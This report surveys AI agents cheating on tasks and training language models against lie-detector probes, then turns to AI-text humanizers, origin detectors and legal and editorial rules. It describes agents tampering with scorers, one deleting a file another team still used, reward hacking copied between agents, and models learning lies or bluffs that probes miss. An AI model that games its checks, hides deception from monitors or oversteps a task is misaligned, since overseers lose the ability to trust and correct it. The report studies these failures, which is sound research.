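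The amount of damage didn't replicate. The over-generous verifier in the second row reduced quality by 0.22 points in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs using different software. It reduced quality in all ten, though in three the reduction was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Several planned follow-up tests failed to explain the difference. The formula's constants changed too. Over-generous verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, by an estimated factor of 3.2, but the plausible range was 1 to 10.5. The results also come from models of about 4 billion parameters on one narrow task.

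### Cheating by current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents running much more capable models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

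The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
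| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Capable agents can evidently be trained without cheating frequently. But a low average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it harder for developers to optimize against them directly.

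Cheating rates can be much higher in other circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Even if a monitor catches a cheat, other agents may still copy it unless the developer removes the rejected work from the shared record.

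## Lie detectors used in training

Tests, rubrics and fact-checks examine a model's output, while a lie detector examines the model's internal states, or activations, for signs that an answer contradicts what the model represents as true. If a model had the news of Netflix's share split in its prompt and still wrote that the shares had fallen 71%, a lie detector might flag the sentence without checking price records.

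### Linear probes

The usual lie detector is a linear probe. At each layer of a language model, a token's activations are a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers record the activations for answers they know to be truthful or deceptive, then fit the weights that best separate the two groups.

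Someone who knows the truth has to label those examples, but the finished probe needs only the activations. Relying on activations also limits what the probe can find, because even a perfect lie detector would not flag an honest mistake.

A probe can also learn something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that when researchers fit a probe only on tasks that call for truthful answers, the true answer is always also the expected one, so the probe may be tracking either. The two differ only when a task calls for a lie. In one such test, two probes that were both perfect on truthful tasks scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same cases.

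*Did you lie?* (2026) reports that, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lies that models were prompted to tell tended to be easier to detect in larger models. But none of these models had been trained against the detectors.

### Rewarding lies that go undetected

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a linear probe during training and measured whether the model stopped lying (repair) or told lies that the probe missed (concealment).

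They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a filtering fault has caused a company's app to recommend inappropriate content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer reports the incident. The other denies it, and ignorance can't explain the denial because the facts are in the prompt.

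The experiment imitates a company whose inexpensive reviewers prefer a smooth lie to an awkward truth. A probe trained on 5% of the examples flags suspicious answers, and expert reviewers check those. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers with three rewards:

- +2 for an undetected lie
- +1 for the truth
- −1 for a detected lie

They converted these rewards into noisy preferences between the two answers. An undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beat it about 12% of the time. (The original paper gives 5% for the second figure, but the rewards imply 12%, the number in a later study by the same group.)

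They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences with two methods. In DPO (direct preference optimization), which is off-policy, the model learns from the dataset's fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is on-policy, it learns from its own answers, scored by a reward model trained on the preferences.

The table shows three of the trained models and the original for comparison. GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

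| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the probe caught | Model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped above 85% once the probe's true positive rate (the fraction of lies it catches) fell below about 75%. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

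The GRPO model in the third row is a clear case of concealment, because almost all its answers scored below the probe's threshold. Many of its lies still scored higher than truthful answers usually do. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more honest answers.

The KL penalty mattered much more with a probe that caught about 70% of lies than with one that caught about 90%. With the 70% probe, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and the wording became increasingly formulaic. The share of lies fell toward zero as the penalty increased.

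The probe caught more than 99% of lies only when it also flagged over 10% of truthful answers, which the company would then pay experts to review.

### Why lying can win when it pays less on average

If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, which is more than the average lie gets once the probe catches over a third of lies. With a probe that catches 57% of lies, the average lie would get only 0.29. Yet the GRPO model trained with that probe lied 93% of the time.

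The calculation treats p as fixed, but p is an average over the lies in the dataset, which other models wrote. A model in training produces its own lies, and a detector catches some kinds more often than others. Suppose it catches 90% of common lies and 20% of rare ones, and the model initially tells the truth 80% of the time, a common lie 16% of the time and a rare lie 4% of the time. Then p is 76%, and the average reward for a lie is −0.28. The average is −0.7 for common lies and 1.4 for rare ones, so a rare lie gets a higher reward than the truth.

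The earlier formula for the ideal trained model under a KL penalty of strength β gives these results for the invented example:

| | Truth | Common lies | Rare lies | Share of lies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 16% | 4% | 76% |
| β = 1 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 43% |
| β = 0.2 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 20% |

With a strong penalty, the model becomes more honest even though rare lies earn the highest reward, because it started out mostly honest. If the penalty is weak, the rare lies come to dominate and p falls to 20%, below the one-third needed for honesty to be the better strategy.

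The same reasoning suggests why DPO did less harm. DPO trains only on the one lie supplied for each question, so the model gets no feedback on lies of its own. A very accurate probe also helps by leaving so few undetected lies in the training data that the reward model can't learn what they have in common. But that protection may weaken as reward models improve. When Cundy and Gleave used a better-informed reward model, the probe generally had to catch more lies before GRPO produced an honest model.

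In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) later compared monitors whose errors were random with monitors whose errors a model could learn to exploit. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it bypass the tests, and penalized answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. Some monitors were real probes or language-model judges. Others were simulated by reversing the correct verdict at random in a fixed share of cases.

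With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The results with simulated monitors matched what such averages predict. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in cheating, and simulated monitors with the same or lower accuracy prevented it at least as well. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform during training, unless its errors are random.

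Honesty can also become more rewarding as a model improves. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied logic problems in which a bluff always earned a fixed reward, while an honest answer earned a larger one only if the model backed it with a list of deductions that passed an exact check. In four runs, honest answers initially earned 95% as much as bluffs on average. Honesty fell at first in all four, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model got better at the deductions. In four other runs, a lottery decided whether an honest answer earned the larger reward. The initial average was the same, but getting better at the deductions didn't improve the odds, and all four runs ended in bluffing.

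### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the lie-detector experiment on larger models. They used on-policy training and adjusted the KL penalty so that models of every size moved about equally far from their starting points. Cundy and Gleave are co-authors, so the study isn't an independent replication.

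With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% from a 405-billion-parameter model. The drop is encouraging, but 14% is still high. At that detection rate, a lie would receive an average reward of −0.97, so a strong average incentive to tell the truth didn't eliminate lying.

The researchers also tried automatically penalizing every flagged answer instead of sending it to an expert. This didn't significantly increase deception, although the results varied widely when the detector caught fewer lies. Automatic penalties would save the company most of its expert labor, since experts would only need to label the detector's training examples.

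Unfamiliar data was a bigger obstacle. A detector trained on one kind of material and used on another could have an impractically high false positive rate. One of the other training sets contained only simple factual statements, half true and half false, which are much easier to collect than realistic lies to a chief financial officer. A developer therefore needs known lies from the setting where the detector will be used, and those may be hard to find if the model rarely lies or lies well.

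### Probe scores as a reward against hallucination

In the lie-detector studies, the probe only influenced the preference labels. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used probe scores directly as a reward. The researchers, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, wanted a model to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it made. Their probes estimate whether a claim is false. This differs slightly from detecting a lie, because a model may state something it is merely unsure about.

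The system uses four probes:

1. The first finds factual claims in a long answer.
2. The second estimates whether each claim is false. If it flags one, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. The third scores retractions.
4. The fourth scores corrections.

The reward is the score from the third or fourth probe, multiplied by ratings for clear writing and staying on topic. These probes are somewhat more complex than a linear probe because they can combine information from several words.

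The probes can be read without a web search, but creating them required one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from the model's answers and checked them online, and the second probe was trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Most of the expense comes before training. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for their own system.

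Applied to Gemma-3-12B-IT, the full system reduced false claims by 58%, choosing the best of 32 attempts to fix each flagged claim. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 points |
| Leaving corrections in the answer makes the rest of it more accurate | 35 points |
| Corrections and retractions resolve existing errors | 13 points |

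Only the first part remains if someone uses the trained model without the probes. The untrained model also made roughly 31% fewer false claims when it had the monitoring probes and left its corrections in the answer, so much of the benefit came from the monitoring.

The 10-point reduction does look like repair. Without the corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so the reduction didn't come simply from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, so any consistent errors it made would be hard to detect, even with the researchers' manual checks.

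The monitor also missed many errors. It caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so training could change what the new model wrote but not the network that scored it. The text also had to be clear and relevant, which limited the ways to earn a high score. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the original's. Prasad and colleagues concluded that learning the desired behavior had been easier than evading the probe, but acknowledged that further optimization might reverse this.

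### Whether a probe stays accurate after training

Training can use a probe's score in two ways. It can make answers with good scores more likely, as with any other reward. Or it can adjust the network directly so that the same answer gets a better score, which means the score can improve without any change in the model's behavior.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, November 2026) compared these approaches. Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles in an environment that contained a file with useful information, which the model was told not to open. After ordinary training, it opened the file every time. When training included a penalty based on a probe, it almost never opened the file, and it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

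Both approaches stopped the cheating. The probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, not far above guessing, when training could adjust the scored activations directly, but stayed between 87% and 90% when the score served only as a reward. A new probe fitted after training reached 97–98% in every case, so the information was still in the activations.

Training with an accurate probe can still produce bad answers. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues used a frozen-copy probe to train two models not to give harmful answers. The training cut their harmfulness scores from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models refused 14–20% of safe requests that might sound harmful. With much longer training, their answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the probe correctly scored as harmless even though they were useless.

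Some independent evidence supports using probes only to choose between answers. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a probe pick a more toxic and a less toxic reply from several, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on those pairs with DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.98. A conventional text-only classifier reduced toxicity further, to 11%. The researchers ran each version once and describe their results as noisy.

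Wong and colleagues found the opposite in their programming experiment. Their probe supplied only a penalty, yet after cheating had become common, the model's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. Similarly, penalizing a model for visible bad reasoning can leave the reasoning hidden without stopping the behavior. Wong and colleagues' probe read the model being trained, while Prasad and colleagues' reward probes read a frozen copy. This difference can't fully explain the results, because some of Fel and colleagues' probes also read the model being trained and stayed fairly accurate.

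A probe that isn't used in training may remain informative even when the model's answers are not. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and later applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff. It still ranked the two kinds of logic problem almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented the truth even though they had stopped reporting it. But all the scores for the problems they bluffed on had moved toward the false answer, and at its original threshold the probe misjudged 55–98% of those problems. Detecting the shift and resetting the threshold would have required newly labeled examples.

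## What evading origin detectors does to facts and to honest writers

Humanizers, the tools that disguise AI text, can fool a detector even if they introduce factual errors. A student who pastes in a correct essay may get back one with a wrong date. Honest writers who never use a humanizer may also change how they write because they fear being falsely accused.

### What humanizers change

Public leaderboards rank humanizers by how often their output passes detectors and how closely it keeps the original's general meaning. The second measure can miss small errors such as a changed date, which barely affects the general meaning. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) therefore compares AI-written texts with their rewrites detail by detail.

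In the October 2026 round of one leaderboard, 11 commercial tools rewrote the same 33 essays, emails, news articles and other pieces. A program checked whether three kinds of detail survived: numbers and dates, names of people and organizations, and phrases in quotation marks, which had to reappear word for word. Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such detail.

Each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35–65% of those 20 texts. The tools did worst on quoted phrases, and none kept more than 4 of the 15. But nine of the 15 weren't anyone's reported words. Some were sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording those does little harm. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11–58%, and 10 of the 11 tools altered at least one in 20% or more of the texts. The table shows five of the tools. Its second column is the average probability of human authorship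 that seven commercial detectors gave to each tool's output.

| Tool | Rated human | Numbers altered | Names altered | Texts with an altered number or name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 96% | 13 of 56 | 8 of 23 | 58% |
| UndetectedGPT | 87% | 7 of 56 | 1 of 23 | 21% |
| HIX Bypass | 77% | 3 of 56 | 0 of 23 | 11% |
| StealthGPT | 60% | 13 of 56 | 6 of 23 | 53% |
| Undetectable AI | 13% | 5 of 56 | 1 of 23 | 32% |

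The program counted rounding and omissions as altered details, so not every altered detail is an error. It also missed some real changes. One rewrite turned advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", but the program counted the 2 as kept because another 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

Only AI systems checked the program's work. The more independent of the two reviews agreed with 26 of 31 flags, so roughly one flag in six may be wrong. The samples are also too small to rank the tools reliably. For a tool that altered details in 7 of 20 texts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 18% to 57%.

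The program compared each rewrite with its source but did not check whether the source was true. A false figure that the rewrite kept therefore counted as a success, and the audit can't measure how many errors the texts contained before or after rewriting. But rewording rarely corrects a false figure, and replacing a correct one adds an error.

### Whether disguise has to cost accuracy

If disguising a text required changing its facts, the tools that evaded detection best should have kept the fewest details. Across the 11 tools, the rank correlation between details kept and evasion was −0.46, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. The confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong tradeoff to none.

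Comparing individual tools suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. Undetectable AI fooled the detectors least, yet it altered a number or name in about a third of the texts. HIX Bypass fooled them far more often and made such changes in fewer texts.

Wang and colleagues also tested an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters, whose prompt tells it to keep every fact and quotation. On AI-styled versions of passages from US government agencies, its four released versions altered at most 3% of numbers and about 1% of names. But they reworded at least 12 of the 18 quoted phrases, most of which were statements by named people.

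The open humanizer didn't disguise the text very well, which weakens it as evidence that text can evade detection and stay accurate. It made the text harder for two of the five detectors in that test to recognize, and easier for the other three. Binoculars' AUROC, for example, rose from 0.54 to 0.65. HIX Bypass is a better example of evasion with few lost facts, although the evidence comes from only 19 texts with numbers or names. Pressure to look human often introduces errors in practice, but a careful humanizer could probably avoid most of them.

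### Altering human writing too

Researchers usually test evasion by altering AI text and comparing it with unaltered human text, although people also correct, translate and reformat their own writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) made the same alterations to both kinds of text. It tested nine openly available detectors on two collections from 2024, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

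The most damaging alteration inserted zero-width characters, which readers can't see. A detector based on average word probability then flagged 98% of the human texts in one collection and all 1,440 in the other. Binoculars, another detector, flagged 62% and 31%.

The word-probability detector was mostly responding to the invisible characters. When only the AI texts contained them, as in the usual test, its AUROC rose from 0.75 to nearly 1, which would have looked like an improvement, but it fell to 0.58 when the human texts contained them too.

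These rates are a worst case, because the researchers inserted so many characters that almost no run of three original letters remained intact. An honest writer is unlikely to do that by accident. Removing the characters before running the detector also lowered the false positive rate from 98% back to 1%.

Rewording is a more realistic risk, and software can't undo it. After a paraphrasing program rewrote the human texts, the nine detectors flagged between 0% and 20% of them. One detector, RADAR, flagged 37% of human texts after machine translation into another language and back, and 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Misspellings and synonyms barely raised the false positive rates. Shill and Nandi didn't test commercial detectors, so their figures can't be applied to products such as Pangram.

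### Getting help with the wording

Even a human editor can change a detector's result. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) examined 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. The editors could use AI tools to catch grammatical errors but not to rewrite. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

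Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. An author who pays for editing therefore runs more risk with one detector and less with another. Binoculars flagged at most 0.1% of the manuscripts either way, so high false positive rates on non-native writing aren't inevitable. (The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works.)

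AI editing has a much larger effect. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 abstracts published in two periods, one before ChatGPT's arrival and one after. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran every version through the humanizer Undetectable AI. The table shows the share flagged among the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, which predate today's chatbots.

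| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original polished by Gemini | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by Gemini | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini's versions after humanizing | 1.5% | 4% |

For the 2023–25 abstracts, the rates after polishing were higher, at 80% and 49%. Authors who only had Gemini polish their abstracts were therefore at least nine times as likely to be flagged as those who also used the humanizer, including those who had Gemini write the whole abstract.

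But the flags on polished abstracts correctly identify AI involvement. Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Whether that is cheating depends on the school's rules. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* acknowledges that a student's own paper may be flagged because they used a significant amount of AI to "clean it up". A school that permits such help can't enforce its rules with a detector that flags it.

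Pangram flagged 15% of the unaltered 2023–25 abstracts, including 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. These aren't necessarily false positives, because nobody knows how many of the authors had used AI. Abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but that analysis mixed originals with AI rewrites.

The near-total evasion that Karr and colleagues found may already be out of date. They used the humanizer Undetectable AI, which was the least successful of the 11 tools in the October leaderboard. Detectors may also have improved, since the study used Pangram 3.2 and Pangram 4 caught most altered text in a later test, though the two tests used different kinds of writing. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, so the effect of evasion on their content is unknown.

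### Accused writers and their evidence

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story that Pangram flagged almost in full. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work", according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). A detector score can't settle the dispute because it is evidence about the wording and doesn't record who chose it.

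A record of how a text was written may not settle the matter either. Drafts are useful evidence, but a chatbot can write them too. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) advises writers to keep an audit trail of their work. It opens with a novelist whose agents withdrew his book from a deal reported at over $2 million after readers of the manuscript said it looked like AI. He denied using AI and complained that "no one asked me anything". In another case, from a newsletter report shared by Schmidt, a debut novelist gave her agent eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but the agent told colleagues that there was still a "significant question-mark" over the book.

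How often this happens is unclear. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* notes that many authors fear a false accusation and that publishers have canceled several books over supposed AI text. Friedman (2026) argues in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that the online panic bears little resemblance to what literary agencies and publishers are doing.

Some accusations also rest on unstable or misunderstood scores. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, quotes James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal*, who retested three *Journal* op-eds that researchers had flagged with Pangram. Of the two listed in the researchers' database as "mixed", one scored 100% human and the other 100% AI, while the one listed as "AI" scored 44% AI. One of the writers said he used ChatGPT to check grammar without pasting in its output, and another said he didn't use AI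 at all.

These inconsistencies are a good reason not to rely on a single scan. Taranto thought they were enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram, but three articles are too little evidence for that, especially since the researchers may have used a different version. deBoer adds, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, that many people read "100% AI" as complete certainty, when the figure is the share of the text that Pangram attributes to AI.

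### The detector makers' reply

Companies that sell detectors reply that the best ones rarely accuse anyone falsely. Pangram claims its tool misidentifies AI use in only 1 of 24,000 cases, according to The Week. An independent comparison found a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. Karr and colleagues got no flags on 306 older abstracts, which is consistent with either figure. Even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

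The difference between those rates matters to people who publish often. If errors are independent, a columnist who writes 200 articles a year has less than a 1% chance of being falsely flagged at least once that year at Pangram's claimed rate, but a 45% chance at a rate of 0.3%.

In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025), Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, said that avoiding false accusations is more important than catching all AI writing. The company also says that schools shouldn't punish a student based on its detector alone. An official in one large Florida school district said that teachers there use it to start conversations, not to grade.

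Pangram's co-founder Max Spero also defends the purpose of detection, telling the Columbia Journalism Review, "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" That is reasonable for a reader who wants a particular person's thoughts. But the former managing editor jadethehooman, in *The Problem With Proving You Wrote It*, cares far more about whether an article is accurate, emotive and worth publishing than about how a detector classifies it.

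### What honest writers do about a flag

*Slate*'s Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, runs articles through Pangram before publishing them and has rewritten original sentences in the hope of passing. Kirshner also worries about starting to think like a chatbot, so some of these revisions may improve the prose, but they don't involve checking facts.

Suppose a historian writes an article without AI and gets one date wrong. If an AI detector flags the article, the historian can shorten some sentences and choose plainer words until it passes, but the date will still be wrong. If a fact-checker flags the date instead, the obvious response is to look it up and correct it.

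But fact-checkers also flag true claims that their sources don't cover, which can lead an honest writer to make an article less informative. Suppose the article correctly says that the village mill burned down in 1871, but the only evidence is a parish register that isn't online. The historian could cite the register, which would help readers, but if the checker accepts only web pages, the flag will remain. The easiest way to pass is then to delete the date or replace it with "long ago".

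Careful writers could often have true claims flagged as errors, because most of their claims are true. Suppose a historian's article makes 100 claims, two of them false, and a checker flags both false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags about 12 claims, about 10 of which are true. If the historian deletes all 12, the article loses about ten facts along with the two errors. Looking up all 12 would let the historian correct the errors and keep the rest, but only if the editor accepts evidence that the checker didn't find.

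A defect monitor can even push writers to change only their style. Wang and colleagues' program flagged a rewrite that changed "two decades" to "twenty years", though the two phrases mean the same thing. A writer who had to satisfy that program would change the words back.

However, a mistaken factual flag is usually easier to contest than a mistaken AI flag. The historian can show the editor the page of the parish register, and anyone who doubts it can visit the archive. A novelist accused of using AI has no equivalent document, since even eleven drafts and a notebook left the agent unsure.

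## Combining checks on origin and checks on error

American courts mostly punish errors in legal briefs, whether a person or an AI made them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output, even when it is accurate. Academic conferences and Wikipedia have rules about both errors and AI origin.

### Rules against errors

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (March 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers. The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered both to pay the other side's legal fees on appeal and double its costs.

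The judges asked whether the lawyers had used generative AI. The lawyers refused to answer, but the judges could still rule. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. They quoted a California decision that bars any citation a lawyer hasn't read and verified, "whether provided by generative AI or any other source".

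Checking the citations required no evidence about who wrote them. One brief cited a case called *Berg v. Knox County* on when a judge must withdraw. The judges searched a legal database and their own archive and couldn't find the case. They found three decisions with nearly the same name, but none dealt with withdrawal.

The city had first raised the suspicion in a footnote to its brief. Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch fake citations, and courts have begun to expect them to. The ABA Journal reports that a California court denied legal fees to lawyers who hadn't alerted it to the other side's fake citations.

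Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered and rejected a rule that would have made lawyers certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the judges explain that they dropped the proposal because existing rules already require accurate filings. They then fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Origin still affected the penalty, because the judges concluded that the lawyer had misled them about using AI and wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have reduced the fine.

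*Fletcher* also notes that lawyers now often submit false quotations from real cases instead of citing cases that don't exist. Looking up the case name doesn't catch a false quotation, so someone has to read the decision.

Fines haven't ended the problem. The law firm Steptoe cites a database of more than 1,600 cases worldwide in which courts have flagged AI hallucinations, usually invented citations. The Sixth Circuit said it imposed its larger fine partly because smaller ones had failed.

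Some conferences have adopted similar rules. ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, rejected over 100 previously accepted papers because they cited nonexistent literature, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". An automated system found suspicious references, and senior organizers confirmed each one. The papers then had to go through the normal resubmission process.

It is easy to prove that a reference is invented, but less clear what that implies about the rest of the paper. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) raises this question about at least 53 papers accepted by another conference, NeurIPS. An experiment can be sound even if one reference is fake, though an author who was careless with references may have been careless elsewhere too. Fortune (2026) reports that a third conference, ICLR, has hired the company behind the NeurIPS findings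 to look for fabricated citations during peer review.

### Rules about origin

Some conference rules depend on origin. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules on language model use that they had agreed to follow. The organizers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The stricter of the conference's two policies banned any use of language models in reviewing. A fact-checker couldn't enforce that ban, because a chatbot's review breaks it even when the review is accurate.

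ICLR targets both AI origin and errors. Authors and reviewers must disclose their use of language models, and organizers reject papers for extensive undisclosed use. A separate rule prohibits making false claims or fabricating data, with or without AI.

The broadest rules on AI origin are laws, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, and requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can detect. An EU amendment gave systems already on the market a grace period, which ended on December 2. According to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

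Organizations that use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission notes that text is exempt if it has undergone human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. By the end of July, about 190 organizations had signed the Commission's voluntary code on how to comply.

The exemption gives publishers a reason to review AI text, but it doesn't require the text to be correct. The AP's Netflix report carried a notice that software had produced it, but it still contained an error. An editor who reviewed such a report today could leave out the notice, even after missing the error.

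China's labeling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require AI services to put visible labels on many kinds of output and hidden labels in the file's metadata, and they forbid maliciously removing or forging them. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026.

### Wikipedia's mixed rule

Wikipedia allows administrators to delete "LLM-generated pages without human review", a criterion that Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup calls its most important provision about AI text. They can skip the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the evidence that counts:

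- leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- references to papers that don't exist
- irrelevant sources, such as beetle research in a computer science article

Style is weaker evidence. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that signs such as curly quotation marks or overuse of "moreover" can't justify deletion on their own.

The criterion is really aimed at pages that no human has reviewed. Anyone who had read the page carefully would have removed the chatbot's greeting and noticed the beetles. If a person invented the references without AI, administrators would be wrong about the page's origin, but the page would still be unreliable.

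This choice of evidence also makes evasion more useful to Wikipedia. A contributor who wants to keep a page has to replace its invented references, which is part of the review the rule requires. If administrators relied on style, rewording would be enough. But the contributor can still skip part of the review by confirming that every cited paper exists without checking that it supports the sentence it is cited for.

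Another Wikipedia procedure uses origin to decide who has to do the checking. Once editors have determined that a user has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows them to revert a series of that user's edits without reviewing each one. Anyone can restore the text after checking, among other things, that its sources are reliable and support it. This saves volunteers' time but also removes correct text. If 20 of a user's 100 edits contained errors, reverting all 100 would remove 80 good edits, some of which might never be restored.

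### Using origin to decide what to check

An editor can also use an origin flag only to choose which texts get a full check. Suppose the editor has time to check 200 of 1,000 texts. AI wrote 200 of the 1,000, and 20% of those contain an error, compared with 5% of the other 800, so each group has 40 faulty texts. Assume a full check never misses an error and the AI-text detector never flags human writing.

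| AI texts that evade the detector | Flagged texts checked | Other texts checked at random | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector used | – | 200 | 16 |
| None | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 27 |
| 80% | 40 | 160 | 20 |
| All | 0 | 200 | 16 |

In the 80% row, the 40 texts still flagged contain 8 errors. The other 960 contain 72, so checking 160 of them at random finds 12 more. Evasion gradually removes the benefit of the detector, but a full check still finds every error in the texts checked, so even in the worst row the editor finds as many errors as with no detector.

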